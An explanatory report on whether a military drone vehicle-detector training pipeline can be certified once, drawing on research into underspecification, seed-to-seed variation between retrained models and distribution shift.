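# Differences between retrained models and the limits of certifying a military training pipeline

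## What it means to certify a training process

Pipeline certification means approving a training pipeline once, with the approval meant to cover the models it produces later. A training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a trained machine learning model, from data preparation, model design, training code and settings to the checks before release. The alternative is per-model testing, in which someone tests each trained model before anyone uses it. The choice matters most to organizations that train the same kind of model repeatedly, as armed forces at war now do. With a sound certificate, a military could field a new model almost as soon as training ended. But running a pipeline twice generally produces two different models, and a certificate based on one of them may be wrong about the other.

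### How a model learns to find vehicles

To build a model that finds vehicles in drone video, developers collect thousands of frames, and people draw a box around every vehicle in them. The model is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in a frame and outputs boxes. At first the boxes are poor. The training code compares them with the human ones, computes an error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this for many thousands of batches of frames. Nobody writes down what a truck looks like. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the algorithm learns on its own which colors, patterns and textures go with which label.

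The weights often start at random values, and the frames arrive in shuffled order. Many pipelines also flip or brighten frames at random so that the model sees more variety. The random seed is the number that fixes all these choices for one training run. A different seed produces different final weights. A pipeline can therefore return many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere, which *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) calls underspecification.

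The usual test uses frames held out of training, because a model can score well on its training frames by memorizing them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in a guide for Pentagon evaluators, describes the standard division. Developers withhold perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the training data to choose between candidate designs, and an evaluator keeps a separate test set that plays no part in training. The error on that test set estimates the error on new frames from the same source. The estimate becomes unreliable if developers use the test results to adjust the model, because the test frames have then effectively become training data. A military that retrains every month against one fixed test set soon has this problem, and the laboratory advises using a fresh set for each test event where possible.

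Even a properly run held-out test covers only the source its data came from. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. For drones, the familiar causes are altitude, camera angle and weather. *Delving into Robust Object Detection from Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2019) treats each combination of these as a separate domain, so low-altitude daytime images and high-altitude night images count as two. Road networks, urban layouts and vehicle types also differ between regions, according to *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025).

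In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organization TNO measured the effect in a detector very like the one in the example. They trained it on infrared drone images from three public collections and scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more vehicles, raises fewer false alarms and draws tighter boxes. The detector scored 63.3 on held-out images from the same three collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on a fifth, filmed from 5 to 20 meters up instead of mostly 40 to 120.

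A model can fail without warning. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an older targeting algorithm that was right about 25 percent of the time, though its confidence was 90 percent. Evaluators therefore need stress tests, each checking a behavior that the held-out test does not. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends testing a model on data from new sensors, threats and environments before fielding it, and plotting how fast performance falls as the data becomes less like the training data.

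### Three kinds of retraining

Armed forces retrain their models because their data shifts, and because an enemy shifts it on purpose. A new camera has different noise, a unit moves from farmland to a city, or an enemy fields equipment that appears in no training frame. In 2026 Russian forces began painting trucks with zebra stripes. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from the University of Texas's Radionavigation Laboratory, explains that such stripes are unlikely to appear in a vision model's training data. Todd Humphreys, who works at the laboratory, told RFE/RL that a classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the pattern and make another round of retraining necessary. Ukrainian engineers already retrain their target-recognition models frequently, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision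 and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. They have plenty of data to use. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, puts one Ukrainian collection at more than 5 million annotated battlefield frames.

"Retraining" can mean three different things, and a certificate that holds for one may not hold for another. Engineers can run the same pipeline on the same data with a new seed, refresh the data but keep the recipe, or change the recipe itself, meaning the model design, the settings or the way they prepare the data. Eker and colleagues did all three in their experiments. They trained every version of their detector three times with different seeds, and the table gives the average score and standard deviation across those runs.

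| Version of the detector | Familiar settings | New but similar setting | New and very different setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data and recipe | 63.3 ± 0.1 | 50.8 ± 0.1 | 25.6 ± 0.3 |
| Real infrared images from the new settings added | 63.8 ± 0.0 | 67.5 ± 0.4 | 52.3 ± 0.3 |
| Artificial infrared images added, best method for the very different setting | 62.9 or higher | 59.3 ± 0.2 | 40.6 ± 0.2 |
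| Artificial infrared images added, worst method | 62.9 or higher | 46.3 ± 1.3 | 21.1 ± 2.3 |

Changing only the random seed made very little difference to the original detector, even in the settings it had never seen. This is encouraging for certifying a pipeline, but the evidence has limits. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed had less influence than it would have in training from scratch. Three runs are too few to show how often a rare bad run occurs. Two detectors with the same average score of 50.8 may also miss different trucks.

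Refreshing the data had a far larger effect: real images from the new settings raised the scores there by 16.7 and 26.7 points, and such gains are the reason to retrain. But the same change in data can raise one model's score and lower another's. Fang and colleagues tested detectors on aerial images of Utah after training them either on images of New Zealand or on a public collection called DOTA. Training on DOTA instead of New Zealand raised the score of one popular design, YOLOv8, from 62.9 to 71.4, but lowered that of its relative YOLOv5 from 63.2 to 57.6. They give only one score for each model and training set, so the seed may explain some of the gap, though the gap is far wider than any that changing the seed produced in the original TNO detector.

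The last two rows of the table are changes of recipe. Real infrared images are scarce, so the TNO team used image-generating models to turn ordinary color photographs from the new settings into artificial infrared ones. In the very different setting, one method produced more than half the improvement that real images would have. Another left the detector worse than before in both new settings, because the generating model sometimes moved the vehicles within the picture while the boxes stayed where they were. But on familiar images, none of the artificial-image recipes lowered the score by more than 0.4 points, so a release check that relied on the held-out test would have shown almost nothing wrong with the damaged detector. The spread between seeds also grew, from 0.3 to 2.3 points in the hardest setting, so a pipeline that was highly repeatable before a change may not be after it.

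In practice, these changes happen together. A team that adds last month's footage will usually draw a new seed and may also fix a labeling script.

### A model, a procedure or an organization

Heimdahl (2011) adopts the US National Research Council's definition of certification as assuring that "a product or process has certain stated properties" and recording those properties in a certificate. Certifying a product is very different from certifying a process, and an authority can also approve the people who run the process.

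Approving a model means approving one particular set of weights. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) takes this view, treating the trained model as a black box and calling for the applicant to keep track of whatever is needed to recreate it, along with the dataset used to certify it. Under this approach, keeping records of the starting weights and the training logs is good practice but may matter less for the certificate. The paper also excludes models that keep learning after deployment, because nobody would have verified the version in operation. By that logic, a retrained vehicle detector is a new model and needs a new approval.

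Certifying a training process means examining how a model was produced. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) proposes an audit that validates the data and algorithms leading to a model without interpreting the model itself. It adds that checking whether a process exists is often more constructive than verifying that the process is correct. This is a fairly modest standard, and the proposal starts with low-risk applications, which do not include vehicle recognition for a strike drone.

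Approval of an organization applies to the developer. The best-known examples are the ISO 9001 quality standard and the Capability Maturity Model, which grades how well a company develops software. *Software Quality Certification* (Emam, 2003) distinguishes both from a certificate for the software that a customer receives. A well-run organization may be more likely to notice that its detector's bounding boxes no longer line up with the trucks in an image, but approving the organization does not measure how well the detector it shipped this week performs.

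Software engineers argued over whether to judge software by the product or by the process that made it long before anyone wanted to certify training. *On Software Certification* calls it strange that regulators test a baby walker against a product standard but judge pacemaker software by generic standards for how it was developed. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains why factory methods do not carry over to software. Statistical quality control uses a sample of goods to infer the quality of the process, and from that the quality of the goods that weren't sampled. With software, the link between process and product is too weak to be evidence of dependability, and engineers rarely produce the same artifact twice.

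Training pipelines partly escape this objection. An engineer can run one a hundred times and measure the resulting models, which no one can do with a team of programmers writing pacemaker software. The link between process and product can therefore be measured, and this is probably the best argument for certifying pipelines at all. But an inspector of machine parts knows which dimension to measure, while someone certifying a pipeline may not know which behavior to test. Testing a hundred detectors on familiar images would not show how they handle striped trucks.

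### The two claims

Call the pipeline A, the training data D and the model that comes out of a run h. Because the seed is random, h is one draw from a distribution of possible models, namely all those that A might have produced from D. Let R be the requirement, for instance that the detector find at least 90 percent of the trucks in a fixed set of snowy test footage with no more than one false alarm per hundred frames. An authority that certifies the pipeline asserts that

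P(h meets R) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the share of failing models it is willing to tolerate. An authority that approves a single model asserts only that "this h meets R".

The allowance δ limits the share of trained models that may fail, while R covers missed trucks. With δ at 0.01, a unit that retrains every week could expect up to one failing detector about every two years, and the certificate would still be true. The certificate also doesn't identify which detector fails. The per-model claim applies to the current detector but doesn't cover the one trained next week.

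The probability also depends on how the seed was drawn. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine learning governance, cites research in which manipulating the order of the training batches alone could make a model generalize worse. A contractor who tries fifty seeds and delivers the model with the best held-out score is not drawing at random either. That selection would have to be part of A and of the pipeline the authority certifies.

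As written, the claim covers only retraining on the same data with a new seed. For refreshed data, the authority must specify which future datasets the claim covers, and the probability must hold across all of them. This is a much broader claim when the enemy decides how its trucks are painted. R may also need to change, since a requirement written for green trucks does not cover striped ones. If engineers change the recipe, A is a different pipeline and the old claim does not apply to it. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023) argues that certification should continue through such changes, using evidence from the training set, the training process and the model's predictions together. Some of the evidence would therefore still be specific to each model.

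The procedure claim could be true in two ways. Runs might vary so little on the behavior R describes that one tested model can represent the rest. That helps only if the tested model passes, and the original TNO detector varied very little in the most difficult setting but performed badly in every run. Alternatively, runs might vary noticeably but always meet the requirement. Suppose R requires a score of at least 50 in the new but similar setting. The original detector scored 50.8 ± 0.1, which is eight standard deviations above the threshold. A detector trained with another of the team's recipes for artificial images scored 54.8 ± 1.8, which is better on average but fewer than three standard deviations above the threshold. Standard deviations from three runs are rough, but on these figures the weaker detector would be easier to certify.

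The case for certifying a pipeline depends on how much models from repeated runs of the same pipeline differ in the behavior that matters in use, which experiments can measure. The differences must be small enough, or the margin wide enough, that nobody needs to test the next model.

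## Google's experiments on identically trained models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained groups of models that differed only in the random seed or another arbitrary choice, and compared them on tests that developers do not usually run. They worked with photographs, medical images, language, health records and genetic data. In each field, models that performed almost equally well on the held-out test differed in ways that could matter to a user. The forty researchers, most of them at Google, named this problem underspecification in a first version of the paper, released in 2020. None of the models was military, but some of the changes the researchers tested, such as a new type of camera, also occur when a drone's vehicle detector is in use.

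### Structural failure and underspecification

A pipeline A is underspecified when running it on D can produce many different models h with almost the same held-out error. Which model it produces then depends on the seed, the order of the data or even the hardware.

Identically trained models nearly always differ in some way, which is harmless unless they differ on something users need. D'Amour and Heller describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and the ones their pipeline enforces. A pipeline can therefore be well specified for one requirement and underspecified for another. Asking whether a vehicle detector's pipeline is underspecified makes little sense without naming the behavior, such as finding trucks in snow or ignoring their paint.

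Statisticians had known a version of this problem since at least 2001, when Leo Breiman described the Rashomon effect, in which many quite different models fit the same data about equally well. It is named after Kurosawa's film, which gives several coherent accounts of the same events. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) treats underspecification as closely related. According to Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), the main difference is that the Rashomon effect does not concern shifted data, while underspecification is mostly about how models behave on it.

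D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar cause of failure in use, a structural mismatch between the training data and the conditions where the model will be used. Suppose the trucks in the training frames always stand on roads, and some are so blurred that only the road indicates they are there. A detector that uses the road as a clue will score higher on held-out frames than one that ignores it, so every successful run will learn to use the road, and every model will miss trucks parked in fields. A new seed doesn't help, because a good held-out score conflicts with good performance in use.

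Suppose all the trucks in the training data are sharp, so that their shape and the road beneath them are equally good clues. Depending on the seed, training may produce a model that relies on shape or one that relies on roads, and only the model that relies on shape will find the truck in the field. Teney and colleagues give a similar example with photographs of birds in nature and cars in cities, where recognizing either the object or the background is often enough to get the label right. They point out that a general preference for shape would not fix this, since color or texture may be the better clue for traffic signs. Someone who knows the task has to supply the information missing from the data.

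A structural failure is easier for a certifier to detect, because all the models share the defect and a stress test of any one of them reveals it. The original TNO detector did badly on low-altitude images in every run, which looks like a structural failure. When a behavior is underspecified, one model can pass the stress test and the next can fail it. To fix a structural failure, developers must change the data or accept a lower held-out score. An underspecified pipeline can already produce models that do well on both the held-out test and the stress test, but developers must find a way to make it do so reliably.

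### Two epidemics that begin alike

The simplest example in the paper has no neural network in it. It uses a standard model of an epidemic, the SIR model, which divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered. Two numbers drive it: β, the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D, the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

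dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

The first term counts new infections and the second counts recoveries. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but almost nothing else about β and D. With β = 0.5 and D = 4 days, the rate is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a day. With β = 0.35 and D = 10 days, it is 0.35 − 0.1, which is also 0.25. In both epidemics the number of infected people doubles about every 2.8 days. If a forecaster fitted the model to most of the early days and tested it on the rest, both pairs would pass equally well.

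The two epidemics separate when susceptible people begin to run out. What counts then is the product βD, the basic reproduction number R₀, which is 2 for the first pair and 3.5 for the second. Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, derives the share of the population infected at the peak, assuming nearly everyone starts out susceptible:

peak share = 1 − 1/R₀ − ln(R₀)/R₀

This gives about 15 percent for the first pair and 36 percent for the second. A health service that planned for the first epidemic but faced the second would have fewer than half the beds it needed.

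D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data by the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains a neural network. The final values, and therefore the forecast for the rest of the epidemic, depended on the starting values. More early data would not have helped much, because more precise counts give a more precise estimate of the growth rate of 0.25 without showing which pair of values produced it.

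Different data would help. Okolie (2026), in *Bayesian Inference in Epidemic Modelling*, fitted the model to 60 days of simulated daily counts, which included the peak, and recovered both numbers to within about 2 percent. Outside knowledge would also help. Okolie notes that studies of the time between one case and the next can narrow down the recovery rate, and contact surveys can narrow down transmission. If doctors already know that patients are infectious for four days, a growth rate of 0.25 means β must be 0.5.

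A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, so its training data leave far more undetermined. To study this mathematically, D'Amour and colleagues analyzed a random-feature model, a simplified network in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the last layer. Two of these models, with different random first layers, had the same risk (average squared error) on data like the training data. The researchers then shifted the inputs in a direction calculated to increase the first model's risk. That risk roughly tripled, while the second model's barely changed. The direction in which a model is vulnerable depends on its random first layer, and in a space with very many dimensions, two such directions almost never align.

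The shift in this result is a worst case, computed from the weights of the model whose performance it was meant to reduce. Fog and snow aren't designed to make a particular model fail, so the result shows how much the performance of two equally good models can diverge but gives little evidence of how much it usually will. However, an enemy who recovered a crashed drone and extracted its model could attempt a similar calculation.

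### Stress tests and three checks

To find out how real models behave, the researchers needed tests of specific behaviors. They used three types.

A stratified test splits familiar data into groups and scores each one separately, since a good overall score can hide a poor one on a smaller group. For the vehicle detector, the groups might be trucks in the open and trucks under trees. A shifted test uses data from a different source or with a known alteration, such as frames from a new camera. A contrastive test changes one thing in an input and checks whether the output changes. For example, an evaluator could repaint a truck in an image and see whether the detector still finds it. Contrastive tests don't need a large new collection of images, but the evaluator must know which changes should not affect the output.

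Two models can score differently on a stress test by chance, because any test has a finite number of examples. The researchers therefore looked for three kinds of evidence that the models differed by more than chance. First, the spread between models should be larger on the stress test than on the held-out test, and too large to be explained by a small number of test examples. Second, the held-out score should give little or no indication of which models will do well on the stress test. Third, there should be systematic differences, signs that the models had learned different ways of solving the task and were not just making scattered errors on borderline cases.

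For certification, the size of the spread determines how much margin a pipeline needs. A certifier can use held-out scores to screen out bad models with little extra testing only if those scores predict the stress-test results. Systematic differences are the most worrying for a user, because a model that has learned to rely on roads will keep missing trucks in fields for as long as it is in service, while scattered errors tend to even out over many frames.

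### Fifty copies of an image classifier

The largest neural-network comparison that varied only the seed used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs that a model must sort into a thousand categories. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with the same data and pipeline but a different seed for each. The models averaged 75.9 percent correct on ImageNet's held-out images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so they were nearly indistinguishable by the usual standard.

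The stress tests included ImageNet-C, a set of the same held-out images damaged in various ways. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to about 20 percent, and the standard deviation between models rose to 2.4 points, about 22 times its value on clean images. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 models would be about half a point apart on clean images and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. With 50,000 test images and an accuracy near 20 percent, chance in the choice of images would contribute less than 0.2 points to the standard deviation, so it cannot explain the spread.

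Pixelation was an extreme case that separated the models much more than some other kinds of damage did. It also drastically lowered every model's score. The ResNet experiment therefore shows both types of failure, because the pipeline was structurally bad at pixelated images and how bad each model was depended on the seed.

Broader pretraining did not remove the effect. The researchers tested 30 versions of BiT, a much larger classifier. All 30 started from the same weights, which Google had pretrained on 300 million images, and differed only in the final stage of training on ImageNet. They were more accurate than the smaller models, classifying about 86 percent of ImageNet images correctly and scoring far higher on damaged images. The spread on pixelated images shrank to under a point, but on low-contrast images it was close to 2 points, again many times the spread on clean ones. Starting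 every run from the same pretrained weights, as the TNO team did with its vehicle detector, evidently does not guarantee that the runs will agree under every shift.

Models with similar average scores can also give different answers on individual images. Any two of the ResNet-50 models gave different answers on about 16 percent of the ImageNet images, or some 8,000 of 50,000, although their overall scores were almost identical. On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed from odd angles and in unexpected places, two models gave different answers on about 51 percent of the images, although average scores barely varied from model to model. If a certificate required only a minimum score on ObjectNet, every model could meet it, but replacing one model with another would still change about half the answers.

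Part of the 51 percent disagreement on ObjectNet reflects a task that was too hard for all the models. They were right on only about a quarter of the images, and two models that are both wrong can easily give different wrong answers. The 16 percent disagreement on familiar images is harder to explain this way.

### New cameras and different skin

Two of the experiments used pipelines built as precursors of medical products. The first reads photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models with different seeds and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' scores varied more on the new camera than one would expect from their results on familiar cameras.

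This experiment is probably the closest parallel to a drone unit that changes its cameras between retrainings. A hospital that tested one of the ten models on its new camera would have learned how that model performed, but considerably less about the other nine. The experiment is good evidence that the spread in scores grew, but with only ten models it is weak evidence of how much. Even if the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one.

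The second pipeline identifies common skin conditions from photographs. The researchers again trained ten models and scored each one on patients with different skin types. Overall accuracy was stable from seed to seed, but accuracy within particular skin types varied more. They presented these results as exploratory, which seems right because a group with a tenth of the patients has about three times the chance error of the whole test. Some extra variation would therefore appear even if the models were equally good for everyone. The results are a reason to test subgroups in every retrained model, but they can't establish that the seed made some models worse for some patients.

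### Language, kidneys and genes

For the language experiments, the researchers used BERT, which Google released in 2018. They pretrained it five times with different seeds and then fine-tuned each of the five versions 20 times, which gave 100 models for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The researchers had each model compare a sentence about someone in a given occupation with two others that differed only in that one described a man and the other a woman. They measured how closely each model's preference between the two followed the actual share of women in the occupation.

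The correlation ranged from about 0.3 in some models to about 0.7 in others. Squaring these figures shows that gender statistics account for about 9 percent of the variation at the low end and 49 percent at the high end. This difference would matter a great deal to a buyer who wanted a model that ignores gender, but the usual accuracy test would be of little use in choosing one.

The two-stage design also showed that some of the difference came from pretraining. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained version relied on gender to a similar degree, while the five groups differed systematically. Fine-tuning the same base model a hundred times would have missed this source of variation. An authority that certified a fine-tuning pipeline using one base model would therefore have little evidence about what happens when the developer switches to another. Later studies of language models have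 examined this question further.

The health-record experiment tested models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital data. The records contain physiological signals, such as blood test results, and operational ones, such as the hour at which a doctor ordered a test. A test ordered in the middle of the night may mean that the staff are already worried, so timing can help to predict illness. But timing also depends on the hospital's routines, so a model that relies on it may do badly in a hospital with different ones. When the researchers altered the timing information and removed some of the laboratory results, models that did about equally well on ordinary records were affected to different degrees. The held-out test had not determined how much each model relied on physiological signals and how much on operational ones.

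In the genetic experiment, the arbitrary choice was which genetic variants to use, rather than the seed. A genetic risk score predicts a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye, by adding up the small effects of many variants. People tend to inherit neighboring variants together, so within one population several of them can stand in for the same stretch of DNA. The researchers built 1,000 scores by picking the stand-ins at random. All performed similarly in the population that supplied the data, but their performance varied more in a population with different ancestry, where the patterns of shared inheritance are somewhat different.

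The researchers then checked whether results in the home population predicted results in the new one. The rank correlation was 0.135, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. With 1,000 scores, this is too large to be pure chance, but it is almost useless for choosing between them. If both sets of results are roughly normal, the better of two scores in the home population would also be the better one in the new population about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

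D'Amour and Heller write that every field in which they ran this kind of experiment showed substantial variation. However, the researchers chose stress tests for behaviors that they had reason to think the data left open. Their results make it hard to assume that a pipeline is well specified, but they don't show how often, across pipelines in general, the seed affects whether a model meets a given requirement. In later experiments with image classifiers, many differences between runs were small.

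### What the researchers recommended

D'Amour and Heller advise developers to first decide which stress tests an application needs. Once developers can measure how well a model meets a requirement, they have several ways to improve the result. They can add altered copies of the training examples, such as pixelated photographs, or pretrain on broader data. They can also build in what they know about cause and effect, as a forecaster might by setting the infectious period from clinical studies. These changes need not lower the score on the held-out test, since an underspecified pipeline can already return models that do well on both the held-out test and the stress tests.

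The extra information can come from experts. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) tests whether feedback based on clinicians' experience can correct models of prostate cancer risk whose predictions don't consistently rise or fall with a single clinical measurement when they should. A military equivalent might be a rule that a truck's paint should have little effect on whether the detector finds the truck. A rule for camouflage netting is harder to state because netting also changes the truck's visible shape.

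Developers may not know which behaviors their data leaves undetermined. Teney and colleagues address this by training several models together and penalizing them for relying on the same features. In one demonstration, three models gave identical answers to most questions about a set of images but used different parts of the images to reach them. This method could help a certifier search for alternative solutions deliberately instead of waiting for a seed to produce one. Identifying the right solution still requires data from the new setting or knowledge of the task.

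Medicine already has a partial precedent for such testing in external validation, which means checking a model on patients from outside the source of its training data. D'Amour and Heller mention that reporting guidelines for medical studies have long included it. They also warn that stress testing usually takes several rounds, because the requirements and the conditions of use keep changing.

### A certificate based on held-out scores

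Suppose an authority trains a vehicle detector 50 times and finds, as with the ResNet-50 models, that the held-out scores are almost identical. It could truthfully certify that the next run will very probably score about the same on familiar frames. But if the requirement R concerns snow, a new camera or fresh paint, that certificate provides very little evidence about P(h meets R), because the held-out scores could be just as consistent whether that probability is high or low.

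A bigger held-out test does not solve the problem. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, made the point for medical imaging by adding the spread between seeds to the usual formula for comparing two methods. The same reasoning applies to a single pipeline. If scores on individual images have standard deviation s, the test contains n images and the runs differ by a standard deviation of δ, then one model's score misses the pipeline's average by a typical error of

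√(s²/n + δ²)

Testing on more images shrinks the first term but does not change δ. For ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs, the first term contributes about 0.2 points and the second 2.4, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from having tested only one model. Sanchez and colleagues found in simulations that when the seed spread was 1 percent, differences of about 1 percent between methods were likely to produce false claims, however large the test set was. They took that spread from studies with at most a few hundred test cases. They expect the spread to be smaller on large test sets overall, though perhaps not within subgroups.

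Choosing the model with the best held-out score also helps little. The genetic scores show how weakly held-out performance can be related to performance on shifted data, and Teney and colleagues conclude more generally that it cannot be used to select models for such data without further assumptions. A developer could select by stress-test results instead, but the authority would then need new data to check the chosen model.

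Even a mathematical guarantee may apply to only one set of weights. Researchers can sometimes prove that no small change to a particular input will alter a model's answer, a property known as certified local robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a standard deviation of 28.8 percent in this measure across ten seeds, and a gap of 83 percent between the best and worst. A proof for one detector would therefore be a poor basis for approving a retrained version.

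A pipeline certificate could still cover behavior beyond the held-out test, but only behavior that the authority wrote into R and measured across many runs. The 50 ResNet-50 models, for example, would be a reasonable start for a claim about pixelated images, because they show both the average and the spread.

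## How much repeated training runs of image classifiers differ

Two runs of the same pipeline rarely get exactly the same score, partly because a test set contains a limited number of images and two equally good models will get different ones wrong. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained hundreds of thousands of networks to separate this noise from real differences in quality. Almost all the variation was noise when the test images resembled the training data, but the real differences were several times larger on images that differed from it.

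### How a finite test set exaggerates differences

Suppose engineers train a model many times, with different seeds, to decide whether a frame contains a truck, and a share q of the trained models answer "truck" on one blurred frame. Jordan relies on class-wise calibration, a property that trained networks approximately have on familiar data. This means that among all the frames on which a share q of the models answer "truck", a share q contain one.

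A randomly chosen model can be wrong about such a frame in two ways. Either there is a truck (probability q) and the model misses it (1 − q), or there is no truck (1 − q) and the model reports one (q). The probability of an error is therefore 2q(1 − q). The variance from run to run, for that one frame, is q(1 − q), which is exactly half the error. If errors on different frames are independent and no model is really better than another, averaging over n frames gives

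variance of the test score ≈ error / 2n

With 10 percent error and 10,000 test images, the variance is 0.10/20,000, or 0.000005, so the standard deviation is about 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points. The best and worst of 50 such models would typically differ by about one percentage point, even though all 50 are equally good.

Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten classes of a standard image collection into two groups in every possible way. Its predictions matched the measured spreads with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. The textbook formula for a proportion would give 0.30 points in the example above, which is too high because that formula treats every frame as equally hard. Most frames are easy for every model and add no variation.

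Any real difference in quality comes on top of this noise.

### 240,000 small networks

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Jordan chose four training lengths (0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the data) and ran each 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The networks with no training guessed at random. After 64 passes, the networks averaged 94.42 percent correct, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a difference of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

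If some random seeds produced better models, those models should also do well on other images. Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and compared each network's scores on the two. The network with the best score on one half was no better than average on the other. The top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

Errors on different images were also nearly independent. In one pair of difficult test images, 36.2 percent of the networks got the first right and 60.7 percent got the second right. If these results were independent, 21.97 percent would get both right, and 21.83 percent did. Independent errors on all 10,000 images would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. After subtracting that noise, Jordan estimated that the networks' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited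 supply of similar images, had a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

This result favors pipeline certification, at least on familiar data. Suppose an authority requires 94.3 percent on this test set, and the pipeline's true average is 94.42 percent. If the scores are roughly normal, about one model in five will fail the test, but fewer than one in a thousand will have a true accuracy below 94.3 percent. If every model were tested against a threshold this close to the average, most of those rejected would be good ones. The pipeline's average over many runs predicts a new model's true accuracy better than the model's own score does. For the same reason, a contractor who tries fifty seeds and delivers the highest-scoring model gains almost nothing in true accuracy.

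The result depends on training the networks fully. After only 4 passes, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points, about 16 times as large, so a unit that cuts training short to field a model overnight may get models of noticeably different quality. The result also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When Jordan doubled it, the true variance rose about fivefold, but the spread on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, a change that an engineer would be unlikely to notice from a handful of test scores.

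### Where the differences are real

Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50 classifier in Google's experiments, on ImageNet. Their scores on the standard test images had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 points, about the same as on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-V2, a new test set built to resemble the original, that estimate was 0.071 points.

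It was larger on every shifted test set: 0.179 points on ObjectNet, 0.181 on ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like pictures, and 0.257 on a set of only sketches. Among 50 runs, one would expect two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point.

These figures support the Google researchers' main finding and may strengthen it. If most of the 0.11-point spread among the ResNet-50 models on clean images was noise too, the true spread on pixelated images was far more than 22 times the true spread on clean ones. But the size of the spread depends heavily on the kind of shift. The spread on sketches was about a quarter of a point, a tenth of the spread on heavily pixelated photographs, and would make little difference to most users.

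Accuracy on one test also poorly predicted accuracy on another. Across the 1,000 ImageNet models, accuracy on the standard images explained less than 1 percent of the variation in accuracy on sketches, and accuracy on ObjectNet explained about 0.1 percent. Only the two test sets with many sketch-like images were noticeably related, with an R² of 0.14. A stress test for snow may therefore not help identify the run that performs best with a new camera.

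Some pipelines are unstable even without a shift. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. True accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. Choosing the best of several runs would therefore produce a better model with BERT-large, but with BERT-base it would mostly select a run that scored well by chance. An authority couldn't predict this difference from the descriptions of the two pipelines, so it has to measure the spread between runs for each pipeline it certifies.

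*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* applies the same split-half check to proofs of robustness to small changes in an image. For handwritten digits, the number of proofs a model passed on 50 images correlated at more than 0.96 with the number it passed on another 50, so models trained from different seeds really did differ in robustness. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31, so much more of the measured difference between models came from which images happened to be chosen.

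### Run-to-run differences on field data

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as a change of hospital, wildlife camera or region. The researchers trained their standard models at least three times on each dataset. They left two datasets out of their comparison of variation because the shifted score came from a small subgroup and would naturally vary more. For the other eight, they reported an average standard deviation of 2.6 points under shift and 2.0 without it, and called the two comparable. The individual deviations they list are even closer, averaging nearer 2.2 and 2.1.

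Koh and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Most of the training sets cover several domains, such as several hospitals, so a clue that works in only one of them is less useful to the model. The researchers also chose settings and stopping points with a validation set that was shifted. For wildlife photographs, it came from cameras in neither the training set nor the test set. A military could copy both steps by training on footage from several regions and selecting models on footage from another. It would need labeled footage from that other region, and the region would have to resemble the one where the unit will fight.

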